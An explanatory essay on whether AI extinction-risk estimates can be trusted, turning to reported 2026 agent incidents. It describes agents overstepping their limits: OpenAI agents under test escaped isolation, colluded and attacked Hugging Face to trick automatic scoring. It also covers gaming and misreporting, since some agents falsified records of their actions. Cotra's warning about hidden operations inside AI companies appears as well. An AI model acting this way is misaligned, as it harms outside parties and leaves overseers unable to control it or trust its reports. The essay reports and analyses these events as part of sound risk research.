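Narayanan and Kapoor take this arithmetic as a reason why the number needs a sound basis. Even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% implies about 30 million deaths on average, while a risk of one in a million implies 8,000. The case for an expensive policy may therefore depend on differences in risk that surveys cannot measure reliably. In the experiment with college graduates described earlier, asking the question differently lowered the answers nearly a millionfold.

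A forecaster's track record may not help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this one is worse.

That figure is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and about 1,000 if every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Forecasters who exaggerate small risks are therefore easier to identify than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But this doesn't answer their other objection, that skill at forecasting floods or coups may not carry over to forecasting human extinction.

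A reader commenting on the essay points out that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They partly answer this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but that is a political principle and does not make the risk any smaller.

Even an accurate estimate of 5% would not show how far a given policy would lower the risk, which is what a government most needs to know. A policy that cut the risk from 5% to 4.5% would save 40 million lives on average, and one that raised it would lead to more deaths. Another reader observes that climate scientists can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Researchers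 who answer 5% may already be taking that work into account.

The 5% figure is therefore a good reason to investigate the danger and to take steps that would be worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor support several such steps, including mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and more research on risks. The dispute is mainly about burdensome restrictions, where the size of the risk matters much more.

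Which side disagreement favors also depends on the rule already in force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how countries might end a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. One existing proposal would keep the limits until there is an "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work. Under that rule, disagreement among experts would be a reason to keep the limits. Finke warns that governments might hesitate to join if a council of experts decided when to relax the limits, because those governments might disagree with the council about the risk.

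### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In early summer 2026, the evidence from AI agents was mixed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI to find out why. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart during a test of their hacking skills, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and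 about 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Agents joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications.

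The investigation was mainly limited to one week. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and those tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

The attack bears differently on the four levels of claim that a hazard warning can contain:

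| Level | What the 2026 evidence adds |
|---|---|
| A mechanism exists | Strong evidence that agents can cooperate, break rules and hide it while pursuing a goal nobody intended |
| Harm is occurring | A real intrusion into another company's systems |
| Harm will reach a given size | Very little, because nobody has measured how the severity of incidents grows |
| The result will be catastrophic | Only indirect evidence, since the agents were trying to pass a test and not to gain lasting power |

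The attack does not fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that the risks of AI will come mainly from deployment, after a system has earned people's trust. The agents were still being tested when they harmed an outside company. The incident does not refute their wider argument that people can find and correct such failures, but it shows that the testing stage needs strong safeguards of its own.

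In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had been wrong about, including the number of agents involved and their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. She doubts there will be another warning this clear, because such agents might be better at concealing what they do.

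Cotra's surprise is informative because she was already worried and had still expected something much less serious. Her 50% estimate is less informative because nobody knows how far a takeover is from any current incident. Scientists can use small asteroid impacts to help predict large ones because they know how impact size and frequency are related, but researchers know of no such relationship for AI incidents.

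Others who were already concerned have become more so. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, so his statement does not show that sceptics are changing their minds.

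Several critics accept that the agents behaved badly but dispute what that means. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks the attack shows that companies must greatly improve how they test and contain agents (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*). He objects to a popular retelling that described the agents as secret "civilizations". *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of rogue agents distracts investigators from the decisions of OpenAI's managers. Security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight instead of panic.

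Conitzer recalls that university researchers at a 2017 conference avoided speculating about the future because exaggerated promises had damaged the field before. He says academics are still more cautious than others, but he now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that they would confidently say AI will not be able to do soon. He considers the risk to computer security undeniable after the year's hacking incidents, but sees less direct evidence that an AI system could design a much more capable successor on its own.

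This is one researcher's impression, but it fits the other evidence. The incidents have made it harder to deny that AI agents can act against their developers' intentions. In a November survey, more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the most advanced development, though the survey does not show whether the typical researcher would still put the chance of extinction at 5%.
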